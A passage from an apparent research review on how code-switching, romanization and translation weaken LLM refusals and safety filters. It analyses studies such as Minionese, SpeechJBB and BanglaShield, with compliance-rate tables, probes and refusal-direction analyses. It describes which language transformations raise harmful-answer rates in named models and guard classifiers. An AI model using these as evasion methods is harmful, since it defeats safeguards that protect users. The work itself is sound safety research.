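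English shared the least with other languages in all three models. Its decoder similarity to them in the late layers was at most 0.09 in Llama, 0.10 in Gemma and 0.25 in Qwen. This is surprising, since the English refusal direction transfers well and masking neurons shared with English weakens safety in other languages. One possible reason is that autoencoders learn more specialised features for a language that is common in their training text. The five best English features could then be too narrow for other languages to use, even if the model handles refusal in much the same way in every language.

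### Changing safety features also changes the language

If harm features are tied to a language, removing them should affect the language of the reply. Upadhyaya and Sikdar switched off the five harm features at one layer while the model generated the first 100 tokens. For Hindi prompts, the share of harmful replies fell from 27.2% to 8.2% in Llama, from 50.9% to 19.6% in Qwen and from 10.9% to 7.5% in Gemma. Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their replies in Hindi, while Gemma largely kept to Hindi.

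In Llama, they repeated this on MultiJail with the same features:

| Language | Harmful replies before | After | Similarity of harm and language features | Fall in share of reply in that language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.2% | 5.1% | 0.18 | 4 points |
| Arabic | 20.9% | 13.6% | 0.33 | 11 points |
| Chinese | 28.5% | 21.7% | 0.41 | 23 points |
| Vietnamese | 26.5% | 19.6% | 0.47 | 20 points |

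More entangled languages generally lost more of their own language, though Chinese and Vietnamese are in the wrong order.

In another experiment, Upadhyaya and Sikdar switched off the Vietnamese harmless features at layer 19 and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. Llama, where the two languages' features had a similarity of 0.03, still replied in Vietnamese. The share of Vietnamese fell by 5 points in Gemma, where the similarity was 0.22, and by 61 points in Qwen, where it was 0.81. Only 64% of Qwen's replies were fully fluent.

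However, layer 19 is about two thirds of the way through Qwen but less than halfway through Gemma. Models determine the language of a reply in fairly late layers, so the same change might have affected the language less in an earlier layer of Qwen.

A second test in Qwen used the same layer but chose harm and harmless features that were nearly unrelated to language. The replies stayed in Vietnamese, and harmful replies fell from 19.6% to 17.2%, compared with a fall to 15.6% using the entangled features. This is the best evidence that the entanglement causes the change of language. It also shows that Qwen has some safety-related features outside the top five that are separate from language.

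### What the harm features represent

The labels for the "harm features" come from the model's replies. Nearly all the prompts are risky, so the features mostly separate risky questions that the model answers harmfully from those it handles safely. Despite the name, a harm feature does not necessarily show that the model has recognised a harmful request.

Removing these features led to fewer harmful replies, and strengthening them for Arabic prompts in Gemma raised harmful replies from 4.7% to 8.8%. If the features represented recognition of harm, removing them should have led to more harmful replies. They behave more like signs that the model is about to comply, and may also reflect topics on which it tends to give harmful answers.

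The judges also counted incoherent replies as safe. After the Hindi intervention, 24% of Llama's replies and 21% of Qwen's were less than fully fluent, so some of the apparent improvement in safety may come from garbled replies. The entanglement result therefore mainly concerns how language relates to the model's behaviour, and it doesn't show whether recognition of harm depends as much on language.

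### A prediction for mixed prompts

None of these studies measured safety features on code-switched requests, but together they suggest a prediction. Suppose that mixing languages moves an activation by an amount δ along a language direction. If a safety direction has a cosine c with that language direction, the safety score changes by

δ × c

With δ = 4, the change is 2 if c is 0.5 and 0.4 if c is 0.1. A hypothetical model that refuses at a score of 5 or more would answer if its score fell by 2, from 6 to 4, but would still refuse if it fell by 0.4, to 5.6.

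Mixing languages presumably disturbs safety more where safety and language features are more entangled. If the measurements are right, Llama and Qwen should be more affected than Gemma. Results on code-switched nouns make this more plausible, because the surrounding language changed the language features most in deeper layers, where entanglement in Llama and Qwen is also strongest.

The prediction is about the size of the change, which could be an increase or a decrease. If Hindi features and harm features point in similar directions, adding Hindi to an English request should make a harmful reply more likely, while adding English to a Hindi request should make one less likely. A mixed prompt could therefore be safer than the same prompt written entirely in Hindi.

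To test this, researchers would compare each mixed-language request with both of its single-language versions, since Gemma already gives fewer harmful replies than the other two models. They would also need the same kind of autoencoder for all three models.

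## How mixing languages changes refusals and the words a model relies on

Several research groups have tested harmful prompts that mix languages. Most recorded the models' replies but not their activations, so their results show how often the models failed to refuse but give only indirect evidence about whether the models represented the prompts as harmful.

### A large rise in harmful answers

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) report the largest effect in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*. They tested open models, including one from Mistral, on questions that mixed English with ten other languages, among them Bengali, Hindi, Arabic and Spanish. The other language supplied the grammatical frame. The share of harmful answers rose from 9% for English questions to 69% for mixed ones, and to over 90% in some languages. Text from real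 social media gave similar results.

Some of this rise may come from the language of the reply rather than from how the models read the questions. In the cases Banerjee and colleagues analyse, both the question and the reply are code-mixed, and a model that has to write in two languages could have trouble producing a refusal even if it recognises the harm. Another of their experiments suggests that the reply language matters. They kept the questions mostly in English, translated a few words, and asked for code-mixed answers. In one version, Mistral gave harmful answers 64% to 65% of the time on average, not far below the 72% for fully mixed questions. Asking for code-mixed answers to questions entirely in English would show how much the language of the reply contributes.

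They also propose a remedy, which is to translate parts of the prompt before the model answers. It recovers roughly 80% of the lost safety. Applied to the overall figures, that would bring the rate of harmful answers down to about

69 − 0.8 × (69 − 9) = 21%

This is a large improvement, though the rate is still more than twice that for English. The improvement doesn't show what went wrong, because translation could help the model understand the request, recognise the harm, or refuse.

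### What word attribution can show

To explain the rise, Banerjee and colleagues used word attribution, which estimates how much each word of a prompt influenced the output. They ranked each prompt's words by influence and scored each word by the inverse of its rank, giving the most influential word 1 and the fourth 0.25. They then compared a word's score in the English question with its score in the mixed-language version, so a word that falls from first to fourth loses 0.75.

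Words such as "disgusting" and "parasites" lost much of their influence when the English question led to a safe answer and the mixed-language version led to a harmful one. Their influence changed little when both versions led to harmful answers or both led to safe ones. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that mixing languages makes the model stop recognising these words as toxic.

That is possible, but the scores can't distinguish it from a failure to act on recognised harm. Suppose a model assigns a word an amount of harm h, and each unit of harm raises its tendency to refuse by g. The word's influence on refusal is then g × h.

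| Prompt | Harm read from the word (h) | Link to refusal (g) | Influence (g × h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Mixed, harm barely recognised | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed, harm recognised but not acted on | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

Attribution gives the same result for both mixed prompts, although the model represents the harm in one of them about as strongly as it does in English. Telling the two prompts apart requires reading h from the activations, for example with a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request.

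The harmful words' loss of influence could also be a result of the harmful answer rather than its cause. Attribution explains a particular output, and harmful words matter a lot for a refusal, while words about the topic matter more for an answer that complies. We would therefore expect the scores to shift whenever a refusal turns into an answer, whatever the reason, and to stay about the same otherwise, which is what Banerjee and colleagues found. Their comparison still shows that mixing languages doesn't disrupt the scores by itself.

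They also found that translating only the most toxic words of an English question produced far fewer harmful answers than full mixing did. This fits poorly with the idea that models comply because they overlook toxic words, since translating those words should then have produced many harmful answers. This test isn't conclusive either, because translation can soften a question, as when "psychopaths" became a Bengali word for mad people.

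### Misunderstood requests and missing refusals

A model that doesn't understand a request can neither refuse it for the right reason nor give useful help. Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) used this in *SpeechJBB* to separate comprehension from safety. They translated 100 harmful requests and 100 similar harmless ones from English into German, Spanish, French and Italian, had GPT-4o mix pairs of languages, and turned the results into synthetic speech. Native speakers checked the text and audio. The researchers then gave the requests to nine models that accept spoken input.

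GPT-4.1 sorted the replies to harmful requests into refusals, deflections (off-topic replies that neither refuse nor help) and compliance. Compared with single-language speech, the average refusal rate fell by only 2 percentage points with one kind of language mixing and by 12 with the other, which the table shows. Each cell gives the percentage for single-language speech, then for mixed speech.

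| Model | Refused | Deflected | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1 → 90.6 | 0.2 → 1.5 | 2.7 → 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 → 79.0 | 0.2 → 4.2 | 6.8 → 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 89.4 → 71.8 | 1.8 → 12.5 | 8.8 → 15.7 |
| Voxtral | 51.4 → 37.7 | 1.8 → 12.3 | 46.8 → 49.8 |
| SALMoNN | 72.0 → 84.3 | 3.0 → 5.0 | 24.8 → 10.7 |
| Average of all nine | 81.5 → 69.8 | 2.0 → 9.3 | 16.4 → 20.9 |

On average, about 60% of the lost refusals turned into deflections. Much of the drop in refusals therefore looks like a comprehension problem, and a study that counted every non-refusal as compliance would have reported more than twice the actual rise in compliance. The results for harmless requests also suggest a comprehension problem, since helpful replies fell from 70.9% to 55.7% and deflections rose from 4.6% to 16.7%.

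But harmful compliance rose while helpful replies fell, and poor comprehension alone should have lowered both. Ceccatelli and colleagues conclude that safety fails separately from comprehension. Gemini, for example, rarely deflected, and most of its lost refusals became compliance. The average rise in compliance is less certain, because GPT-4.1 and two human annotators disagreed mainly about whether a reply was a deflection or compliance, though they almost never confused compliance with refusal.

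Based on the share of harmless requests that received helpful replies, the models refused about 25% of harmless requests in single-language speech and 28% in mixed-language speech. Mixing languages made them refuse fewer harmful requests and slightly more harmless ones, so the gap between the two refusal rates shrank from about 57 percentage points to 42.

Overall rates need careful interpretation. Voxtral handled mixed speech fairly well, giving helpful replies to 68.5% of harmless mixed requests, but it complied with about half of the harmful ones. It complied with harmful single-language requests almost as often, so mixing languages explains little of its compliance. SALMoNN appeared to become safer with mixed speech, but its refusals are poor evidence that it detected harm, because it also refused 61.8% of harmless single-language requests and could hardly transcribe speech.

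Ceccatelli and colleagues also tested the models on spoken maths problems, transcription and topic classification. Some models that scored well still often complied with harmful requests. These tests did not mix languages, so the harmless mixed-language requests better show whether a model understood the mixture.

Even those requests don't show that a model recognised harmful intent, because it could understand enough of a mixed request to give a relevant answer but miss what made it harmful. The experiment does show that complete incomprehension can't explain all the failures.

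Confused replies also occur with written prompts. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a multilingual model that responded to some code-mixed prompts by answering in the wrong language, treating them as translation tasks or producing incoherent text. None of these replies can be classified simply as harmful or harmless.

### Changing the language of one part

Earlier red-teaming studies, in which researchers deliberately try to provoke unsafe replies, found that code-switched prompts draw more such replies than English ones. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked more narrowly whether it matters which part of a request changes language.

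The researchers divided each harmful request into two parts and wrote each part in English, Chinese or Spanish, giving nine versions. The rest of the sentence stayed in English, so eight of the nine versions are mixed. The final comparison used 190 requests that passed an automatic check that their intent was preserved in every version.

| Model | Refused in English | Unsafe replies in English | Highest rate of unsafe replies in a mixed version |
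|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 3.2% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek | 97.4% | 2.1% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4% | 11.1% | 25.3% |

These increases are much smaller than the one Banerjee and colleagues found, and GPT-5.4-mini was almost unaffected. The last column also shows only the worst of eight versions, so it overstates the typical effect. But the studies used different questions, models and judges, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

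Zhou and colleagues tested whether it matters which part is translated by comparing the effect of translating one part with that of translating the other into the same language. In Gemini and DeepSeek, refusal rates differed by about 5 points in three comparisons and hardly at all in the fourth. None of these differences was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Mistral showed a clear difference of 13.7 points in Spanish but only 2.6 in Chinese, and GPT-5.4-mini's differences were below 2 points. No general rule seems to hold across models and languages. The two parts also differ in length, so each comparison changes the amount of translated text as well as its role.

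To check comprehension, Zhou and colleagues separately asked Gemini to state both parts of each request. It got both right for 70% of the prompts. Among only the pairs of prompts it understood, the differences in refusal were 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese, compared with 5.3 for each before the other pairs were excluded. Misunderstanding therefore probably doesn't explain the differences, although Gemini may read a request differently when its only task is to parse it.

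The study also examined how reliable the labels are. Two language models judged every reply, and two people labelled a sample of 185. The people's final labels marked 15 replies as unsafe. The main judge marked 20, including 6 that the people considered not unsafe. The two sets of labels still agreed on 96.2% of the replies, because most were easy to recognise as safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement p_o with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

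κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.962 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) ≈ 0.78

Agreement on refusals was κ = 0.92. It is easier to judge whether a model refused than whether its answer was harmful. In a pilot study, switching to a second judge raised the share of the same Gemini answers rated unsafe from 6.4% to 17.4%, so a 10-point difference between two papers may come entirely from using different judges.

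Studies also define refusal differently. SpeechJBB classifies a reply that avoids the question as a deflection, while Zhou and colleagues count it as a refusal. Wang and colleagues, who tested refusal directions on PolyRefuse, counted any reply that was not a refusal as compliance. SpeechJBB counts a blank reply as a refusal, but Zhou and colleagues treat it as missing data. Mixed prompts seem to produce more odd replies, so these choices affect results for mixed prompts more than for English ones.

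### Filters that err in both directions

Many services also run a separate filter that checks text before a model answers or a post appears. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) collected prompts for image generators from people in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India. They ran two filters, ShieldGemma and Perspective API, on the code-mixed prompts and their English translations.

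| Change from English to mixed version | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English, safe when mixed | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Safe in English, unsafe when mixed | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Unsafe in both | 3.33% | 15.66% |

Rastogi and colleagues emphasise the first row. ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of the prompts in English, and 39% of those passed when mixed. But the second row is nearly as large, so mixing made the filters more inconsistent than lenient. The total share of flagged prompts fell only from 5.46% to 4.90% for ShieldGemma and from 20.9% to 20.6% for Perspective API.

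Some of the changes look like errors. In one example, a filter accepted a prompt for an image of a man holding a rope but flagged it when the word for rope was "igiya". The comparison doesn't show which label is right overall, because the participants chose prompts that produced harmful images, and the wording was often harmless.

In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) used posts with known labels, so they could count errors. They trained a multilingual encoder to detect hate speech in English and used English posts to set its thresholds. The system allowed posts scoring below 0.031, flagged those above 0.8 and sent the rest to a human reviewer. They then tested it on 3,017 English posts and on versions of those posts that mixed Tamil and English.

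| Outcome | English | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| All posts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% |

Here, mixing languages made the system miss less hate but flag more harmless posts, and it doubled the work for reviewers. For example, the system did not flag the English statement that Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group, but it flagged the mixed-language version.

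Mixing languages mostly raised low scores. Of the harmless posts that the system allowed in English, 34% went to review when mixed, while almost none moved from review to allowed. Some high scores also fell, and about a third of the harmless posts flagged in English went to review instead. A threshold chosen on English posts can therefore be wrong for mixed ones. Aziz and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied thresholds from high-resource languages to low-resource ones.

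The size of the effect depends heavily on the detector. With another model, MetaHateBERT, false flags on harmless posts rose from 2.9% to 43.6%. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues point out that errors like this fall mostly on people who mix languages in everyday writing.

### Three ways of writing Bangla

The studies so far mostly compare mixed text with English. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from Bangla and separates the effect of adding a second language from the effect of changing the script. The researchers labelled 10,245 prompts as safe, offensive, harmful or severe. Every prompt appears in Bangla script, in Latin letters, and in a code-mixed form with an average of 40% of the words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The replacement was automatic and did not follow the grammar of natural code-switching.

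They tested six general language models and three guard models, which are trained to detect unsafe text. They also trained their own classifier, BanglaShield, by fine-tuning a small encoder on all three forms. The table gives the percentage of unsafe prompts that each model labelled as safe.

| System | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models, average | 47.0 | 49.1 | 63.4 |
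| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 |
| BanglaShield | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Mixing in a second language made little difference, while romanization made most systems much worse. Of the systems that Kabir and colleagues did not train themselves, only Llama Guard 3 missed fewer romanized prompts than prompts in Bangla script. The small effect of mixing doesn't contradict the large rise that Banerjee and colleagues found. These systems already missed many unsafe prompts in Bangla script, so they can do about as badly on mixed prompts as on Bangla ones and still do much worse than in English.

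Replies changed in a similar way. The language models responded appropriately to 78.3% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script, 77.0% of those in code-mixed form and 68.0% of those in romanized form. Kabir and colleagues infer that one model, Command A+, didn't understand the romanized text. It labelled 87.8% of romanized unsafe prompts as safe but rarely helped with the harmful ones. It also responded appropriately to only 25.2% of romanized offensive prompts, for which the correct response is a useful answer.

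A model's label for a prompt is also a poor predictor of whether it will refuse. In Bangla script, the language models labelled 34% of the severe prompts as safe, yet across models and written forms they gave real assistance in only 5% to 22% of their replies to harmful and severe prompts. They must have declined many requests they had labelled safe, so using a model's own labels as a filter reduced harmful compliance by only about five points.

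Jamil and Rafi (2026) found in *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models* that seven models were worse at detecting unsafe content in Urdu written in Latin letters, whether it was mixed with English or not. Models trained to follow instructions or to reason did better, which suggests that training can reduce the problem.

BanglaShield's results also support this. The classifier has only 237 million parameters, but its macro-F1 was 87.8 in Bangla script, 88.3 in the code-mixed form and 84.4 in Latin letters, while the language models averaged 38.4, 36.1 and 30.7. Macro-F1 is an average over the four labels that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Training on all three forms made the classifier more consistent across them.

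The classifier's ability to detect harm is less certain. Of the 698 safe prompts in the test set, 576 are customer complaints that Kabir and colleagues generated from product reviews with fixed templates. The training data contain similar complaints, so the classifier could do well partly by learning to recognize templated complaints. These are easy to tell apart from harmful prompts, much like the everyday instructions in Alpaca. The language models were also at a disadvantage because they had no training on the four-level labels. A harder test would use harmless Bangla questions that resemble dangerous ones, written in all three forms.

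## Probing harm in code-switched and romanized prompts: the Minionese study

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) rewrote harmful requests in several ways, including code-switching and romanization, and examined models' activations as well as their replies. They proposed a different internal explanation for why models answer each form.

The main figures on harm detection cover only fully translated prompts, each in a single language. The paper reports no separate activation results for code-switched or romanized prompts, so its explanations for those two forms are inferences from how often the models refused.

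### Matched pairs in four forms

Ifebi and colleagues started with 385 harmful English requests from AdvBench. They used GPT-5.4 to replace the harmful phrases in each request with harmless ones, and human reviewers checked that sentence structure and length stayed the same. One of the harmless versions asks for a letter that encourages peace and support.

They used 18 languages, including English, in four tiers by amount of training text. Tier 1 has the most and Tier 4 the least. Every pair appears in four forms:

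- full translation
- repeated translation, which goes into the language, back into English and into the language again
- code-switching, which translates only the stretch where the harmful and harmless versions differ and leaves the rest in English
- transliteration, which puts the full translation into another script, usually Latin

This gives 385 × 2 × 18 × 4 = 55,440 prompts. Only the code-switched ones combine two languages.

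Zhou and colleagues point out that the benchmark has no reversed version, in which the shared words change language and the differing words stay in English. This makes it hard to separate the effect of mixing languages from the effect of translating the differing words. The translation is also word by word. In the paper's harmless Japanese example, the word for "support" is misspelled and the Japanese words don't form a grammatical phrase.

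The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. The table gives average compliance rates where the paper states them, and rates for individual languages otherwise.

| Form | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full translation | about 8% in Tier 1 (Llama) | over 70% (Llama); in Tier 4 alone, nearly 80% in Llama, 55% in Qwen and 35% in Aya |
| Repeated translation | 51% in one case, against 14% for full translation | 48% in one case, against 15% |
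| Code-switching | moderate to high | 42% to 85% in three Tier 4 languages |
| Transliteration | 84% to 99% in several languages with non-Latin scripts | near 0% in several Tier 4 languages |

Compliance with fully translated prompts depends strongly on the tier. With code-switching it also rises towards Tier 4, but less steeply.

Ifebi and colleagues also sorted the combinations of language and form into those where a model mostly refuses and those where it mostly complies. Llama mostly refused in 80% of the combinations in Tier 1, 75% in Tier 2 and 31% in Tier 3. The researchers found almost no combinations in between, and infer that refusal works like a threshold. But code-switching produced intermediate rates in Aya, from 42% to 62%. The paper also reports that Aya mostly complied in 95% of the Tier 4 combinations, which would be 19 out of 20, but this conflicts with the 0% compliance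 it reports for two of them.

### Compliance without a harmful answer

Ifebi and colleagues removed incoherent replies, translated the rest into English where necessary, and used the classifier WildGuard to label refusals. They counted all other replies as compliance. Their filter for incoherence checks only a reply's language, characters and length, so a fluent English answer to a misunderstood request would pass. They report perfect agreement between WildGuard and human judgments on a random sample, but don't give the sample's size. Even if WildGuard labelled every refusal correctly, the replies counted as compliance might not be harmful.

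The choice of measure can change the result almost completely. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 AdvBench requests into four languages with little training text, three of which are also in Tier 4 here, and tested Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted a request as answered if any of the four replies lacked a standard refusal phrase.

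They then had another model rate how specific (s) and how convincing (c) each reply was, on scales from 1 to 5. Refusals scored zero, and other replies scored

(s + c − 2) / 8

A request now counted as a success only if its best reply scored above 0.5, and the success rate fell to 2.7%. The test is strict, since a reply rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5 and fails, but strictness doesn't fully explain the low rate. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

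WildGuard should recognise refusals better than a list of phrases does. But a reply that only translates the request isn't a refusal, and because it is in English, it would also pass the coherence filter. Misunderstanding is a realistic concern for models of this size. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could identify the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in four lower-resource languages.

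The failure rate on code-mixed prompts also depends on how a benchmark counts confused replies. Cohere Labs describes a small Aya model that refused 66% of harmful code-mixed prompts and gave confused replies to about 30%. Its failure rate would be about 4% on a benchmark that counts only harmful replies, but 34% under the rule in Minionese, which also counts confused ones.

In other cases, most non-refusals are harmful. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) describes a human audit of 44 replies that did not effectively refuse harmful prompts. Of these, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed a refusal with other content, 6 were confused and 4 redirected the user safely. The compliance rates in Minionese are therefore best read as rough upper limits on how often models gave harmful help, and the true rates could be slightly or far below them.

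The harmless prompts paired with the harmful ones could have narrowed this down, as the harmless requests did in *SpeechJBB*. Ifebi and colleagues generated replies to the harmless prompts but don't report how the models handled those prompts.

### A subspace for harm and a threshold for refusal

To study harm detection, Ifebi and colleagues trained logistic regression probes separately for each language and layer. They placed the probes' weight vectors for different categories of harm side by side in a matrix:

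W = [w₁ w₂]

The harmfulness subspace is the span of these vectors, after dropping any directions that contribute very little. There were only two categories, "all" and "unknown", so the subspace has at most two dimensions. The "unknown" prompts presumably also belong to "all", so the two vectors could be nearly the same and the subspace close to a line. This method would produce a "low-rank" subspace for any language, not just the low-resource languages that the paper describes as using one.

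The refusal direction r is the difference in means between English prompts that the model refused and those it answered, scaled to length 1. In their account, the model refuses when

r · h > τ

where h is the activation at the last token of the chat template and τ is 0.95. If harmful prompts carry a harm signal but stay below τ, the paper calls this subthreshold activation.

The paper gives no reason for choosing 0.95, and the same value is unlikely to suit all three models. Along a refined version of the refusal direction, the average gap between harmful and harmless English prompts was 2.8 in Llama, 6.1 in Aya and 9.7 in Qwen. A distance of 0.95 is about a third of the gap in Llama but a tenth of the gap in Qwen.

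Ifebi and colleagues then classified each combination of language and layer:

| Label | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream failure | too weak to trigger refusal | not triggered |
| Downstream failure | present | suppressed |
| Mixed failure | weakened | weakened |

Most combinations were mixed, a few in Tier 4 were upstream, and none were downstream. This suggests that fully translated prompts seldom produce a strong harm signal that the model then fails to act on. The results fit better with the model representing harm too weakly.

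But the labels are less clear than they look in the table. When discussing the results, the paper describes mixed failure as harm being present while refusal falls short of the threshold, which is close to its own definition of downstream failure. It also gives no cut-off for when a harm signal counts as weakened. As the method is described, every language and layer receives one of the three failure labels, even where the model reliably refuses. The absence of downstream failures may therefore be due as much to the definitions as to the models.

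### Translated prompts: harm below the threshold

The first of the three proposed explanations is that prompts in low-resource languages produce a harm signal too weak, or too far from the refusal direction, to trigger a refusal. It is the only one that Ifebi and colleagues tested with activations.

In Tiers 1 to 3, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards in all three models. AUROC was lower in Tier 4, where it approached 0.5 in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu.

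Training a probe in each language improves on testing English-trained probes in other languages. The Swahili probes in the Minionese study reached at least 0.85, while Balani and Panda's English-trained probes stayed below 0.8 on Swahili hard negatives in two of the same models, so the English-trained probes may have missed part of the signal.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the harmless prompts here are probably easier to recognise. They were made by replacing harmful phrases with pleasant ones, so a probe can succeed by detecting unpleasant words, whereas many safe prompts in XSTest contain words that sound dangerous. AdvBench also contains near-duplicates, which is why Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50 requests. If near-duplicates remain among the 385, some will appear in both the training and test data and raise the AUROC.

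These probes read the last template token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations track refusal more closely than harmfulness. A probe at that position could do well in Tier 1 by detecting that the model is about to refuse. This is less likely to explain the Tier 3 results, because the models often don't refuse there. Those results are therefore reasonable evidence that the activations contain some information about harm that doesn't lead to refusal.

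For Yoruba and Zulu, Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the harm representation itself collapses. The failure of a probe trained in the same language is better evidence for this than the failure of one trained in English. But the probe's performance approaches chance only in late layers, and harm might still be detectable in an earlier layer or at the last token of the request. Poor machine translation could also explain the result. The two prompts in a pair differ in one phrase, so if translation garbles that phrase, even a model that handles the language perfectly couldn't distinguish them.

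The gap along the refined refusal direction is more direct evidence of a weak signal.

| Model | Gap in English | Average gap in other languages | Share retained | Compliance with translated Tier 4 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 6.1 | 3.8 | 62% | about 35% |
| Qwen | 9.7 | 5.3 | 55% | about 55% |
| Llama | 2.8 | 0.75 | 27% | nearly 80% |

The models that retain less of the gap outside English comply more often in Tier 4. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, but the order is what the explanation predicts. The explanation also fits the lower scores that Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages.

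A small gap along the refusal direction shows that harm isn't reaching refusal, but not whether the model represents the harm somewhere else. In Tier 4 the gap is close to zero in all three models, and Ifebi and colleagues treat this as further evidence that the harm representation has collapsed. But the gap is also close to zero for Swahili, which belongs to Tier 3, where the probes can still detect harm.

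Another result goes against the explanation that refusal fails because it receives too little harm signal. If that were the cause, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. The correlation across languages was +0.53 in Qwen, as expected, but −0.68 in Llama and −0.79 in Aya. Correlations this strong suggest that the two signals are related, although the paper calls them decoupled.

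### What the angles between languages show

Ifebi and colleagues also compared each language's harmfulness subspace with the English one, using the first principal angle, which is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. It is 0° when the subspaces share a direction and 90° when they are orthogonal. The angles were 40° to 65° in Tier 1 and about 85° to 90° in Tier 4. They conclude that harm in low-resource languages lies in a misaligned subspace.

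Noise in the probes could produce much the same angles. The researchers had 770 prompts per language to estimate thousands of weights, and many different weight vectors can separate the same prompts. Suppose that two languages share exactly the same harmfulness direction, of length 1, and that each probe adds noise of length k at right angles to that direction and to the other probe's noise. The cosine between the two weight vectors is then

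1 / (1 + k²)

With k = 1, the cosine is 0.5 and the angle is 60°, which is typical of Tier 1. With k = 3, the cosine is 0.1 and the angle is 84°, almost the Tier 4 value, even though the true directions are still identical. Noise would probably be larger in Tier 4, where the signal is weaker.

Training two English probes on different halves of the prompts would show how large the angle is when the language stays the same. Without this comparison, the angles don't seriously challenge Wang and colleagues' finding that refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages. That study used differences in means, which are less sensitive to this kind of noise. The angles also don't measure how far a harm signal lies from the refusal direction, because both subspaces describe harm.

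### Romanized prompts: a collapse nobody has measured

The second explanation is that romanizing a request makes the harm representation collapse before it can affect refusal. Ifebi and colleagues base this on compliance rates, which are high for transliterated prompts in languages with non-Latin scripts and near zero for languages written in Latin script.

The near-zero rates look unreliable. All the Tier 4 languages already use Latin letters, so romanizing them should change little apart from accents and other marks. Yet for two of them, Qwen's compliance fell from 75% and 90% with full translation to 0% with transliteration. Removing accents is unlikely to restore refusal completely, and the paper doesn't explain the drop. One possible explanation is that missing data was recorded as zero.

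The differences from English that the paper reports for Qwen are also inconsistent. The paper reports that transliteration lowers compliance by 38, 44 and 48 percentage points in three languages compared with English. Compliance can't go below zero, so the English rate would have to be at least 48%, but Wang and colleagues measured 9.6% for the same model on a similar set of prompts. Two of the three languages have a rate of 0%, which would imply two different English rates, 38% and 44%.

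The high compliance rates are more plausible because Kabir and colleagues also found that most systems miss more unsafe prompts in romanized Bangla. But a high rate can't show that the harm representation specifically collapsed, since the model may have misunderstood the whole request, or recognised the harm and not refused. The text itself also loses information, because the paper's romanized Chinese has no tone marks and a syllable like "shi" could stand for dozens of characters.

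Experiments on harmless text suggest that changing the script alters a model's activations considerably without erasing the meaning. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for neurons and features that respond mainly to one language. For each one, they measured how often it was active in each language, and computed the entropy of the resulting shares p:

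−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

A neuron that is active in only one language has an entropy of 0, while one that is equally active in ten languages has an entropy of about 2.3. The Minionese study kept the neurons with low entropy.

Romanized and native-script versions of the same sentences shared few of these units (Jaccard index typically below 0.3), and romanized text shared almost none with English. The separation persisted in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, even though these models could translate romanized text fairly well. Verma and colleagues suggest that a change of script may affect safety by activating different parts of the model, even when the model understands the request. However, their method discards any unit that is active in many languages, and a shared representation of harm would most likely involve such units.

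*One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) compares sparse autoencoder features for Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic. The same sentence in the two scripts had a feature similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.19 for unrelated Serbian and English sentences. This shows that models can preserve at least some meaning across a change of script, although Serbian is a favourable case because both scripts are in everyday use and models have probably seen plenty of each.

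Gurgurov and colleagues found that native-script and romanized versions of a sentence become easier to tell apart in later layers, and that their activations become less similar. If romanization mainly caused the model to misread the text, one might expect the largest difference near the input. But they averaged over all the tokens in a sentence, so, as with Anchor Bias, the late layers may partly reflect the model's predictions of what comes next. None of these studies used harmful requests, so we don't yet know whether romanization weakens the harm signal.

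### Code-switched prompts: is language identification the problem?

Ifebi and colleagues propose that code-switching disrupts "language-identification routing", largely independently of how well the model represents the request. They use "routing" loosely, since none of the three models is a mixture-of-experts model with a router, and the paper doesn't identify any other component that performs the routing.

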